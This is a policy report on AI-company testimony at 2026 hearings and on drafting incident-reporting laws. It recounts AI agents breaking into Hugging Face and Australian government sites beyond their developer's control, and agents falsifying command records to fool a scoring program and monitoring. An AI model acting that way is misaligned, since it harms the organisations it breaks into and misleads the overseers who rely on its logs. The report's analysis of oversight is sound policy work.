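A change in format is likely to help more. House rules let a committee give selected members more than five minutes each to question a witness, or have its staff ask the questions, for up to an hour in total, split equally between the parties. A staff lawyer with half an hour could have followed up on Altman's equity. Long sessions also have limits. House members spent nearly 12 hours with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and he often said he could not remember.

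### What the companies would not answer in New York

The companies' representatives gave few direct answers at the New York City Council's hearing on 5 October 2026, even though it lasted nearly ten hours, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*, and all 51 members could take part. This was partly because of whom the companies sent. The Council had called Altman and other heads of AI companies, as Gioino (2026) noted in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, but the companies chose less senior people, as Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* on the morning of the hearing.

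Menin began by asking each company to quantify the risk from AI in the worst catastrophic scenario. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she did not know and did not think it mattered whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Dwyer repeated that the percentage did not matter and said the commitment to safety did.

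The other companies were not much more precise. BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’* reported that Shane Cahill of Meta said he did not have the company's exact framework in front of him. Google's Alice Friend said no scientific basis was rigorous enough to put precise probabilities on certain catastrophic risks. Logan Graham of Anthropic said his company had worked on measuring risks for four years and published reports on how likely it considered certain kinds of threat. Menin concluded that none of the four could quantify the risk of something cataclysmic.

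Friend was probably right about the science. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so any company's number would have been a personal judgement. Menin's conclusion was also a little unfair to Anthropic, since Graham had told her where to find estimates for narrower risks.

Menin could have followed up on another part of Dwyer's answer, that companies should not train models unless they could make "an extremely strong case" that humans could keep them under control. A committee can apply that standard. Menin could have asked whether OpenAI wrote down such a case before training the model that attacked Hugging Face, and who approved it. A witness who did not know could have sent the answer later.

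Menin also wanted each company to promise under oath not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by a third party the company had not chosen. According to ABC Color, Dwyer replied that OpenAI would not release models it did not consider safe, and that it had delayed releases before and would do so again. Her answer left the decision with OpenAI even if a model failed an outside evaluation. She was more definite about regulation, acknowledging that voluntary commitments and self-regulation were not enough and saying that OpenAI supported specific rules for the most advanced models.

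Menin seemed equally frustrated when she asked about legal liability for models that cause serious financial loss or death. Ya Libnan reported that the companies gave no direct answer. Friend restated Google's view that anything illegal without AI is still illegal with it, but this does not settle whether the developer, the business using the model or the person prompting it should pay. Company witnesses have good reason not to answer, since lawyers could quote them in a later case. Lawmakers who want to change liability law may learn more from the companies' contracts with their customers.

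Dwyer may have been unable to answer a question about OpenAI's treatment of its staff. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI dismissed researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. According to Dugan, who covered the hearing for the Journal, Dwyer said she was not involved in the decision and did not know whether that was the reason for it. She added that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. Eleven days later, SpaceXAI's representative similarly testified that she had been unaware that the company had dismissed Devin Kim, who says he lost his job after raising safety concerns about Grok.

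Both women may have told the truth. A company that sends a witness from its policy department can avoid a question about its personnel decisions without anyone lying. The Council could have announced the subject beforehand and asked for someone who took part in the decisions. The companies might still have declined to answer, but they would have had to give a reason, such as employee privacy or the risk of a lawsuit.

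### What the former employees added

The former employees gave the most alarming evidence in New York. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September after also working at OpenAI, thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. These estimates have no better scientific basis than one from Dwyer would have had. The testimony does show that some people who worked on the technology took the danger seriously enough to leave, though a panel of people who resigned over safety cannot represent everyone who stayed.

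Some of their other claims would be easier to check. Coxon said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer checked it very carefully. A committee could ask a developer what share of its code changes a person reviews, and whether that share has fallen. Turner said he had sent Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures to try to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon. By his account, Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing the pages. Google could confirm or deny this from its own records.

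Daniel Kokotajlo said that OpenAI had taken days to discover the agents' attack on Hugging Face, and the company's own timeline supports him. He also claimed, more generally, that developers' ability to spot misaligned AI was poor and getting worse, but he was less well placed to judge that because he had left OpenAI in 2024.

Kokotajlo and Turner testified by video link under subpoena, while Coxon came voluntarily. A subpoena can help even a willing witness. Someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement can say that the law required an answer, which may make it riskier for a former employer to sue.

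### How Altman's views on licensing changed

Even a clear answer from an executive can go out of date. In May 2023 Altman told Kennedy that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences and enforce safety standards. He also said he would require independent auditors to check the models. Several senators, who often heard companies ask them not to regulate, were visibly surprised.

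Eight days later Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might have to leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat within two days. The following month Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 from automatically counting as high-risk. This does not prove that he misled the Senate, because a person can support one kind of regulation and oppose another. But senators would have been better able to judge his offer if they had known about the lobbying.

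By May 2025 Sam Altman was telling the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, reported that Altman still wanted Congress to reject mandatory approvals when he visited Washington in June 2026, according to people familiar with his lobbying. He also asked for more money for testing at the Commerce Department, and for scientists there with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. A few days earlier, President Trump had asked companies to voluntarily let the government test models for up to 30 days before release.

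A licence covers a company's work over a longer period, while an approval covers a particular model, but both let the government stop a developer that fails to meet a safety standard. Altman recommended giving the government that power in 2023 and opposed it in 2026. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, such as stronger foreign competition or doubts about whether officials could judge the models, but a witness has no duty to return to a committee and explain a change.

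After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI again supported mandatory national rules, as Dwyer's testimony confirmed. It would therefore be wrong to quote the 2023 testimony as the company's current view, or to treat Altman's lobbying in June as opposition to all binding rules. Before relying on old testimony, lawmakers should ask whether the company still stands by it, and whether the company supports the exact wording of the bill they are considering.

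### OpenAI's apology in Sydney

The Australian hearing shows what a more senior witness can add. In September 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that OpenAI's agents had breached government websites in June, including a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for about a month before it told the government. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reported that Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry on AI and Kwon flew in from the United States and opened with an apology.

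Kwon gave the joint select committee on AI an explanation that a local policy manager might not have felt free to offer. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter, so they wrote to technical contacts and did not tell ministers, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He accepted that this was a mistake. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

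That was probably the most useful answer of the session. The company had little reason to exaggerate the point, and the answer suggests that the Australian government could not count on finding such breaches by itself. Kwon said OpenAI would welcome a legal duty to report them. He offered some evidence that the company was already reporting faster, since the week before it had alerted New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. The state could confirm when it received the alert, but checking when the company first noticed the breach would require OpenAI's logs.

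The committee could not establish how many breaches there had been. Kwon said OpenAI had found no incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already public, but it was still reviewing tests going back to November 2025. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. One incident can affect several organisations, so the committee could not use that number to check the figure of more than 80 incidents in California's complaint against the company. It would have to ask for a list of incidents to determine the total.

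Kwon also said that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to improving alignment had "substantially increased" and was now a low double-digit percentage. Without the earlier share or a definition of alignment work, nobody can tell how much changed. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no comparable breach of an Australian government website. This is reassuring if the search could have detected such a breach, which the committee can't judge without knowing the method.

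Australian committees can take evidence in private and decide later whether to publish it. This would suit questions about how an agent got into a government website. Kwon's explanation for the delay would be better heard in public, because Australians had an interest in hearing why their government waited weeks for the news.

### Companies that are not in the room

A hearing can make an industry look more responsible than it is, because the most cautious or cooperative companies are the most likely to attend. When New York's council questioned SpaceXAI on 16 October, Kim, a former employee in dispute with the company, testified that only three of its 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there. He also said that the company had considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable, EFE reported. The Council would not have heard these claims if it had stopped after hearing from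 the four companies that came on 5 October.

Google and Meta were also building large models in May 2023 but did not testify beside Altman, and senators could not safely assume that those companies shared his view of licensing. Chinese developers are even harder to question. In New York, Menin asked how to balance safety with the technology race against China, and Kokotajlo and Turner both replied that the race should not lead American companies to take reckless risks. That is a reasonable argument about American conduct, but the Council learned nothing from it about how Chinese companies test their models.

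A committee's report should say which companies gave evidence and avoid drawing conclusions about "the industry" from their evidence. The committee could also send absent companies the same questions in writing and publish the replies, including any refusals.

### Whether hearings help large companies shape the rules

Critics of the May 2023 hearing argued that Altman's licensing proposal would have suited OpenAI. An established company can pay for the lawyers and tests that a licence requires, while a start-up or a university group releasing an open-weight model might not be able to. Economists call this regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and turn it to their own advantage.

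There is some evidence that the hearing influenced what senators proposed. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a plan for AI legislation that included licensing by an independent oversight body. But Gary Marcus, who had no AI company to protect at the hearing, had also called for a new agency, so the idea cannot be credited to Altman alone. Congress did not enact the plan.

OpenAI's later conduct is hard to reconcile with the theory that it wanted licences to shut out competitors. A company with that aim would hardly have lobbied against mandatory approvals in 2025 and 2026. In August 2024 Kwon also opposed a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models, although OpenAI would have been one of the companies best able to comply. He argued that such rules should come from the federal government. It seems more likely that OpenAI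 found it easy to support regulation in general but resisted particular rules when they might constrain it.

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favour some goals over others. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Seventeen interviews can't show how often companies succeed, but they suggest that a committee should look at which subjects executives avoid as well as which rules they request.

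Private meetings probably suit this kind of influence better than hearings do. The public knows about Altman's lobbying in June 2026 only through unnamed people, and a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner would not disclose the agenda of a meeting with Altman planned for July, as Stanciuc reported. At a hearing, critics can hear what an executive wants and respond to it. If committees refused to call executives, the executives could still make the same requests in private.

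The best argument for calling executives is that junior staff often cannot commit the company to anything. Kwon could describe a change in how OpenAI handled breaches, while Dwyer did not accept the release rule that Menin proposed. This difference supports the argument, although it could also reflect the different questions they faced. A more senior witness might also have refused the rule, but Menin would then have known that the refusal came from the company's leadership.

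Even a chief executive's promise does not bind a company for long. The company can adopt a different policy next year, and a broken promise is not perjury if the witness meant it at the time. Regulators may be able to act if the company misled its customers, but a legislature that wants a lasting obligation has to put it in a statute. Legislators would do well to draft the clause first, with help from people who do not work for the companies, and then ask each executive which words they would change and why.

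### Following up after a hearing

Committees can repair many of these weaknesses after the hearing, most easily by sending questions for the record. These are written questions, and the committee publishes the answers with the transcript. Witnesses get time to find figures they lacked at the hearing, and members do not have to fit complicated questions into five minutes. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, left many questions open when he testified to Congress in April 2018. That June, the company sent a House committee about 750 pages of answers. In them, Facebook listed 52 companies with which it had shared user data and disclosed that it had given dozens of app developers extra time to use data about people's friends.

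Lawyers usually edit such answers, so the questions need to be as precise as a good document request. The October hearings left some obvious questions to ask.

| What the witness said | What the committee could ask for |
|---|---|
| Dwyer: companies need an extremely strong case that humans can control a model before training it | The written case for OpenAI's most capable model, with its date and the name of the person who approved it |
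| Dwyer: she did not know why OpenAI had dismissed researchers | An answer from the executive who made the decision |
| Friend: what is illegal without AI is still illegal with it | The clauses in Google's standard contracts that limit what it pays if a model causes a loss |
| Kwon: OpenAI had found no further Australian incidents | The search method, the period it covered and the final list |
| Kwon: alignment received a low double-digit share of computing power | The share a year earlier and the kinds of work included |
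| Castillo Madrid: she was unaware of Kim's dismissal | The number of SpaceXAI staff in safety training, month by month |

Staff interviews are slower but better for working out what happened. Committee staff could interview the engineers who handled OpenAI's alert of 27 June, ideally before the executives testify, so that members can ask the executives about specific decisions. The engineers will probably bring company lawyers, and may say less with them in the room.

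The committee should also publish its conclusions. In January 2026, a New York State Senate committee held a hearing on high-risk uses of AI, with separate panels for workers, AI companies, organisations that use AI, academics, campaigners and community groups. The chair's *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026), published in May, sets out the evidence panel by panel. Companies and their critics can correct a written account like this, and members can use it long after the hearing.

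Finally, before the first session ends, a chair can set a date for the witness to return. American law requires the head of the Federal Reserve to report to committees of both chambers twice a year, so members can ask how the last forecast turned out. The Australian committee could schedule OpenAI's return for soon after the company expects to finish its review of tests since November 2025. Kwon would then have to give a final number or explain why the review was late.

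## Writing a duty to report incidents

OpenAI told Australia's parliament in October that it would welcome a legal duty to report breaches like those of Australian government websites. How much such a duty reveals depends on its wording. Lawmakers have to decide which events count, when the reporting period starts and how long it lasts, who receives the report, what it contains, and what the legislature and the public later see.

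California, New York and the European Union have already made these choices. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's briefing. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines for these reports.

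The table sets out the main provisions. The American columns follow the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the statute in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI laws.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (Article 55 and the Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
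| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that it happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same | No separate deadline |
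| Normal recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Follow-up reports | Optional | Optional | At least every four weeks until the incident is over, and a final report within 60 days after that |
| Summary for legislators | Yearly from January 2027 | Yearly from January 2028 | No regular one |

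### Which events count

California and New York require a report if any of these things happens:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
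- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

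Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The two laws therefore leave out most near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Research on reporting systems tends to include them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, in line with the literature on safety in other industries. The practical reason to include them is that a death or a billion-dollar loss will probably reach the news anyway, while only the developer may know about an agent that got out of a test environment and did no damage. OpenAI's staff saw a near miss of this kind in late May. The EU Code calls for near-miss data only as background to a serious incident.

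Both states count incidents that happen inside the company. Their reporting forms must include a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use of a model, which would make no sense if only released products counted. The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but under the Commission's guidelines, the duties for the most capable models run from the start of training. A developer could argue that a research model it never meant to sell falls outside the Act.

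Earlier American drafts were broader. SB 1047, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, or when technical controls suffered a critical failure. New York's legislature passed a similar definition of an incident in June 2025, but the amended RAISE Act replaced it with the one California had enacted. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a CSIS comparison of state and international rules, found more generally that modest bills mirroring existing industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed.

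### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53

California did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's report that the incident fell outside the existing disclosure rules. The state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

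The category for loss of control requires "death or bodily injury", so it doesn't cover this incident. OpenAI lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense, since they spent days breaking into another company against OpenAI's wishes, but nobody died or got hurt. The category for stolen or altered weights has the same requirement.

The incident falls outside the catastrophic-risk category because it did too little damage. The agents' conduct matches the definition, as they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But they reached a limited set of datasets and several credentials, and there is no sign that this cost Hugging Face anything close to $1 billion. The statute defines the risk by the size of the harm, so it seems strained to argue that such a risk "materialises" as soon as this kind of conduct causes any harm.

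The deception category, however, does not require an injury. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had falsified the record of the commands they ran, and developers rely on such records to monitor their models. The attack happened during a test, but OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke deception of its own staff, so the exemption for tests probably doesn't apply.

OpenAI would have two good answers. It could say that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, which is neither a control nor a monitoring system. It could also say that small falsifications by agents whose safeguards it had deliberately reduced did not demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute does not define how large an increase must be to count as material, or what baseline to use. A critic could reply that hundreds of agents cooperated in an unauthorised cyberattack, and that much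 better evidence of increased risk is unlikely to appear before a disaster.

OpenAI therefore arguably had a duty to report under the deception category, if it used enough computing power on the unreleased model for it to count as a frontier model. A court would probably hesitate to penalise a company under such vague wording. California legislators could still ask the Office of Emergency Services whether it considered this category, and whether it had seen the transcripts when it reached its view.

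New York's definition would give the same result. The RAISE Act also covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026) describes Hugging Face as based in New York, but it is not obvious that an unreleased model "operates" there when it breaks into a New York company's systems.

The EU Code fits the attack best because it explicitly mentions cyberattacks. But it may not cover the internal prototype, which OpenAI described as not intended for public release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. The commercial GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller role, which may have been enough to bring the attack under the Code if the breach of Hugging Face was sufficiently serious.

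The next table shows when a report would have been due under each definition if that definition had covered the events. It gives deadlines counted from both 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and 27 June, the date of the monitoring alert.

| Rule | Does it cover the attack? | Due, counting from 20 July | Due, counting from 27 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 15 days | Probably not | 4 August | 12 July |
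| RAISE Act, 72 hours | Probably not, and not yet in force | 23 July | 30 June |
| EU Code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | Possibly, through GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 July | 2 July |

OpenAI announced its role publicly on 21 July, ahead of every deadline in the third column, so a shorter deadline would have made little difference to how quickly the public learned of the attack. The June dates matter more, because the main attack ran from 11 to 13 July. If the definition of an incident had been wide enough to cover the alert, a 72-hour rule would have required a report 11 days before the attack began, while a 15-day rule would have allowed OpenAI to wait until the second day of the attack. An agency might not have acted on such a report, since OpenAI's own on-call staff saw no need to stop the test, and officials who knew less might well have agreed.

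### OpenAI's request and California's response

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI meant conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections to stop models from getting around a developer's own controls.

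Press accounts presented OpenAI's new position as a reversal. Constantin called SB 53 a law OpenAI had "once fought", and Engadget wrote that the company had opposed it in 2024. But SB 53 dates from January 2025, and the 2024 bill was SB 1047. Diario TI instead called the new position a change of emphasis. It noted that OpenAI had written to Newsom in August 2025 asking him to align state rules with federal and international ones, but had not mentioned SB 53 by name.

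The request addresses a real weakness, though probably not the main one. SB 53 already covers models in internal use, and the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law because it did not meet the requirement of death or injury. A monitoring duty would have produced evidence, but that evidence might not have been sent to anyone. If California required reports of incidents that fit OpenAI's description of a serious incident, the attack on Hugging Face would be covered. The events of May might not be, because the agents may have got past only OpenAI's own controls.

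A broader trigger could cover both by requiring a report whenever a model in training, testing or use enters an outside computer system without permission or defeats a control meant to keep it inside a test environment. Nobody would have to prove an injury, intent or a rise in catastrophic risk, all of which are hard to judge in the first few days.

California's legislature had little time to act on OpenAI's request because the session ended less than two weeks later. Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here's what they passed* (2026) described a final week dominated by wildfire liability and children's safety on social media. The legislature does not appear to have amended SB 53. On 4 September the law's author, Scott Wiener, joined the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws in asking AI companies to negotiate a safety pact among themselves,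 with outside verification. The legislators said they did not see the pact as a replacement for legislation, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Pho reported that Wiener thought choosing the narrower law over SB 1047 had been a mistake.

In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, still listed getting enough information on serious incidents to the government among California's remaining tasks. The law's annual review may not help much. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the list omits "critical safety incident". New York's office can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act and can add some reporting requirements by regulation. In California, an ordinary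 bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028.

### What starts the clock

The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal is a better test of the reporting deadline than the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI took much longer to disclose it. OpenAI's agents gained access to the portal on 18 June. The company discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

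OpenAI gave notice about a month after it discovered the breach, so it probably found it around 10 August. From that date, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 13 August, a five-day rule by 15 August and California's 15-day rule by 25 August. If OpenAI had instead found the breach on 31 August, California's deadline would have been 15 September and the notice would have been on time. Under a 72-hour or five-day rule, the notice would have been late whichever day in August OpenAI found the breach.

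The news would not have come before August under any of these deadlines, because they all start from what the developer knows. At least 44 of the 84 days had passed when OpenAI found the breach. A deadline can't run from the breach itself, since a company can't report something it has not noticed. But if it runs from discovery, a company with poor monitoring discovers less and so reports less. OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty would therefore be a useful companion to a reporting duty.

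The statute should also specify whose knowledge counts. SB 53 uses the word "discovering" without defining it, so a company could argue that it discovers an incident only when someone senior understands it. By OpenAI's account, that took more than a month in the case of the agents' message board. To prevent this argument, an AI law could copy the wording of American health-privacy rules, which treat an organisation as knowing about a breach once any employee or agent knows, or would have known with reasonable diligence.

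New York's wording is better than California's in this respect, because a company that has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred cannot put off the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion. But the Act gives two starting points for the deadline, joined by "or", and does not say that the earlier one applies. Adding "whichever comes first" would remove the doubt. American securities regulators faced a similar problem when they gave listed companies four business days to disclose a cyberattack after deciding that it was material, so they also had to require companies to make that decision without unreasonable delay.

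### How long the clock should run

OpenAI explained the Medicare delay by saying it wanted more facts first, which is the usual argument for a longer deadline. Early reports often lack detail and are sometimes wrong. In its first disclosure, five days after the attack began, Hugging Face guessed wrongly about the kind of model behind the attack. Three days after OpenAI traced the attack to itself, it could have named the victim and one of the models involved, but a full account took weeks longer.

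The law can deal with this by requiring two reports. A short one within 72 hours would give the authority enough information to warn others, and a later one would explain the causes. The EU Code works roughly like this. Under California's and New York's laws, a developer "may" file an amended report when it learns more, so a company could send a few vague sentences on time and legally stop there. Changing "may" to "shall" and adding a deadline would burden a cooperative company very little.

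### Who receives the report, and what it contains

California requires developers to report incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. New York chose its financial regulator, which already supervises banks' cybersecurity. The EU uses its specialist AI Office. Each can ask other experts for help, but an agency with no technical staff of its own may not know when it needs to.

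The Medicare case shows that none of these arrangements ensures that the victim of a breach is told. If OpenAI had reported the breach to California within 15 days, SB 53 would have let the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services pass the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The law does not mention foreign governments or the organisation that a model broke into. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include Australia's government, but it does not have to. The EU provisions do not require a developer to tell the victim either, although data-protection law might if the breach exposed personal data.

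A reporting law should require the developer to notify the affected organisation directly, and should specify whom to contact. For a government system, the national cybersecurity agency would be a better contact than the technical contacts OpenAI chose in the Medicare case. OpenAI says it gave New South Wales 48-hour notice about a later breach, which suggests that such a duty is workable.

The contents of an incident report matter almost as much as the deadline. California and New York require the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. They do not expressly require the company to say which model was involved, how it found out, who was harmed, or what it has done since. The EU Code calls for a description of the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, and the company's response. A later report under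 the Code must also analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed.

At least three more items would be useful in a report, judging by the experience of 2026. The developer should state when anyone at the company first noticed a related problem, which would have revealed the events of late May. It should state whether it had switched off safeguards, because that affects how much anyone can infer from the incident about the product on sale. It should also confirm that it has preserved the logs. A committee could request all of this afterwards, but that would take weeks and the company might resist.

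Both states must also accept reports from members of the public, so Hugging Face could in principle have used California's system on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. The agency must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. If several victims reported similar attacks, an agency that reviewed their reports might connect them before the developer did.

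### What the legislature and the public see

In California and New York, individual reports are exempt from public-records laws. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with "anonymized and aggregated information".

With so few companies, that phrase could leave a summary almost empty. If only one developer had an incident, the agency might withhold most details to avoid identifying that developer. Readers also could not tell whether a count of zero meant that nothing went wrong or only that nobody got hurt. Legislators could ask the agency to add the number of reports it decided did not qualify, with a sentence on each.

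California's law lets the agency send individual reports to the Legislature, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety, but does not require it to send any. A committee that wants to see the reports should arrange access and confidentiality rules in advance, rather than leave the decision to an official during a crisis.

New York's summary may be more useful to the minority party. From 2028 the office must send it to the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and to the chairs and ranking members of two committees. The summary must include any changes to the law that the office recommends. In the EU, information that companies provide under Article 55 is confidential, and members of the European Parliament have no automatic right to see it.

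### Would a broad definition produce too many reports?

The usual objection to a broad definition is that companies will report everything to protect themselves, so the authority will miss the few cases that matter. Other reporting rules have led to over-reporting. American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year, far more than investigators could follow up individually. When the EU's 72-hour rule for data breaches took effect in 2018, Britain's data-protection regulator received about 500 calls a week. About a third of the callers decided, after talking to staff, that the breach did not need reporting.

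Those duties apply to thousands of organisations, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. If five developers each had 80 incidents a year, roughly the number California alleges at OpenAI, an authority would receive about 400 reports a year, or eight a week. A small specialist team could read them all. NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation receives around 100,000 reports a year, many of them near misses, and its analysts pick out the urgent hazards.

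The objection is stronger if the law counts every unauthorised action separately. About 7% of some 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack contained a falsified command, so those transcripts alone would require around 90 reports. A rule should therefore treat actions with a common cause as one incident. The EU Code already lets companies include several similar incidents in one report.

Separate tiers for serious and lesser events would reduce the burden further. A developer could have 72 hours to report that a model had entered an outside system or escaped a test environment, and could list lesser events, such as near misses, in a quarterly count. In California and New York, large frontier developers must normally send the same agencies a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They could include the count with that summary.

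On the evidence so far, too few reports are a bigger risk for California than too many. If a broad definition brings in a year of trivial reports, the legislature can narrow it, but it may never find out which incidents a narrow definition left out. Sorting the reports will still take work, and Ziosi lists how to triage incident information as one of the choices California faces. A legislature that widens the definition should also pay for people to read the reports.

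### Federal bills and state laws in December 2026

Congress has not passed an incident-reporting law for frontier developers. The most detailed proposals come from Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. On 4 June they published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

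The draft included its own duty to report safety incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its definition of an incident was broader than the states' definitions in some respects and narrower in others. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws.

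Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in late July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows California's four categories but drops "death or bodily injury" from two of them. Any loss of control over a frontier model or unauthorised access to its weights would count as an incident. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly qualify, although the bill does not define "loss of control". The sponsors had probably settled this wording before they knew of OpenAI's role, since their summary is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that role.

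Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says Congress would receive emergency orders against dangerous models but does not mention copies of incident reports. A committee that wants the reports would need to add a clause.

In return, states would lose the power to impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for incident reporting, transparency about catastrophic risk and outside audits. According to the summary, the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although the word "new" could suggest that existing laws would survive. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, objected that the bill doesn't make the ban on state rules depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency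 sections, the ban could remain in force with nothing to replace the state laws.

The bill seems unlikely to pass in this Congress. In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it does not appear to have advanced since. It lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

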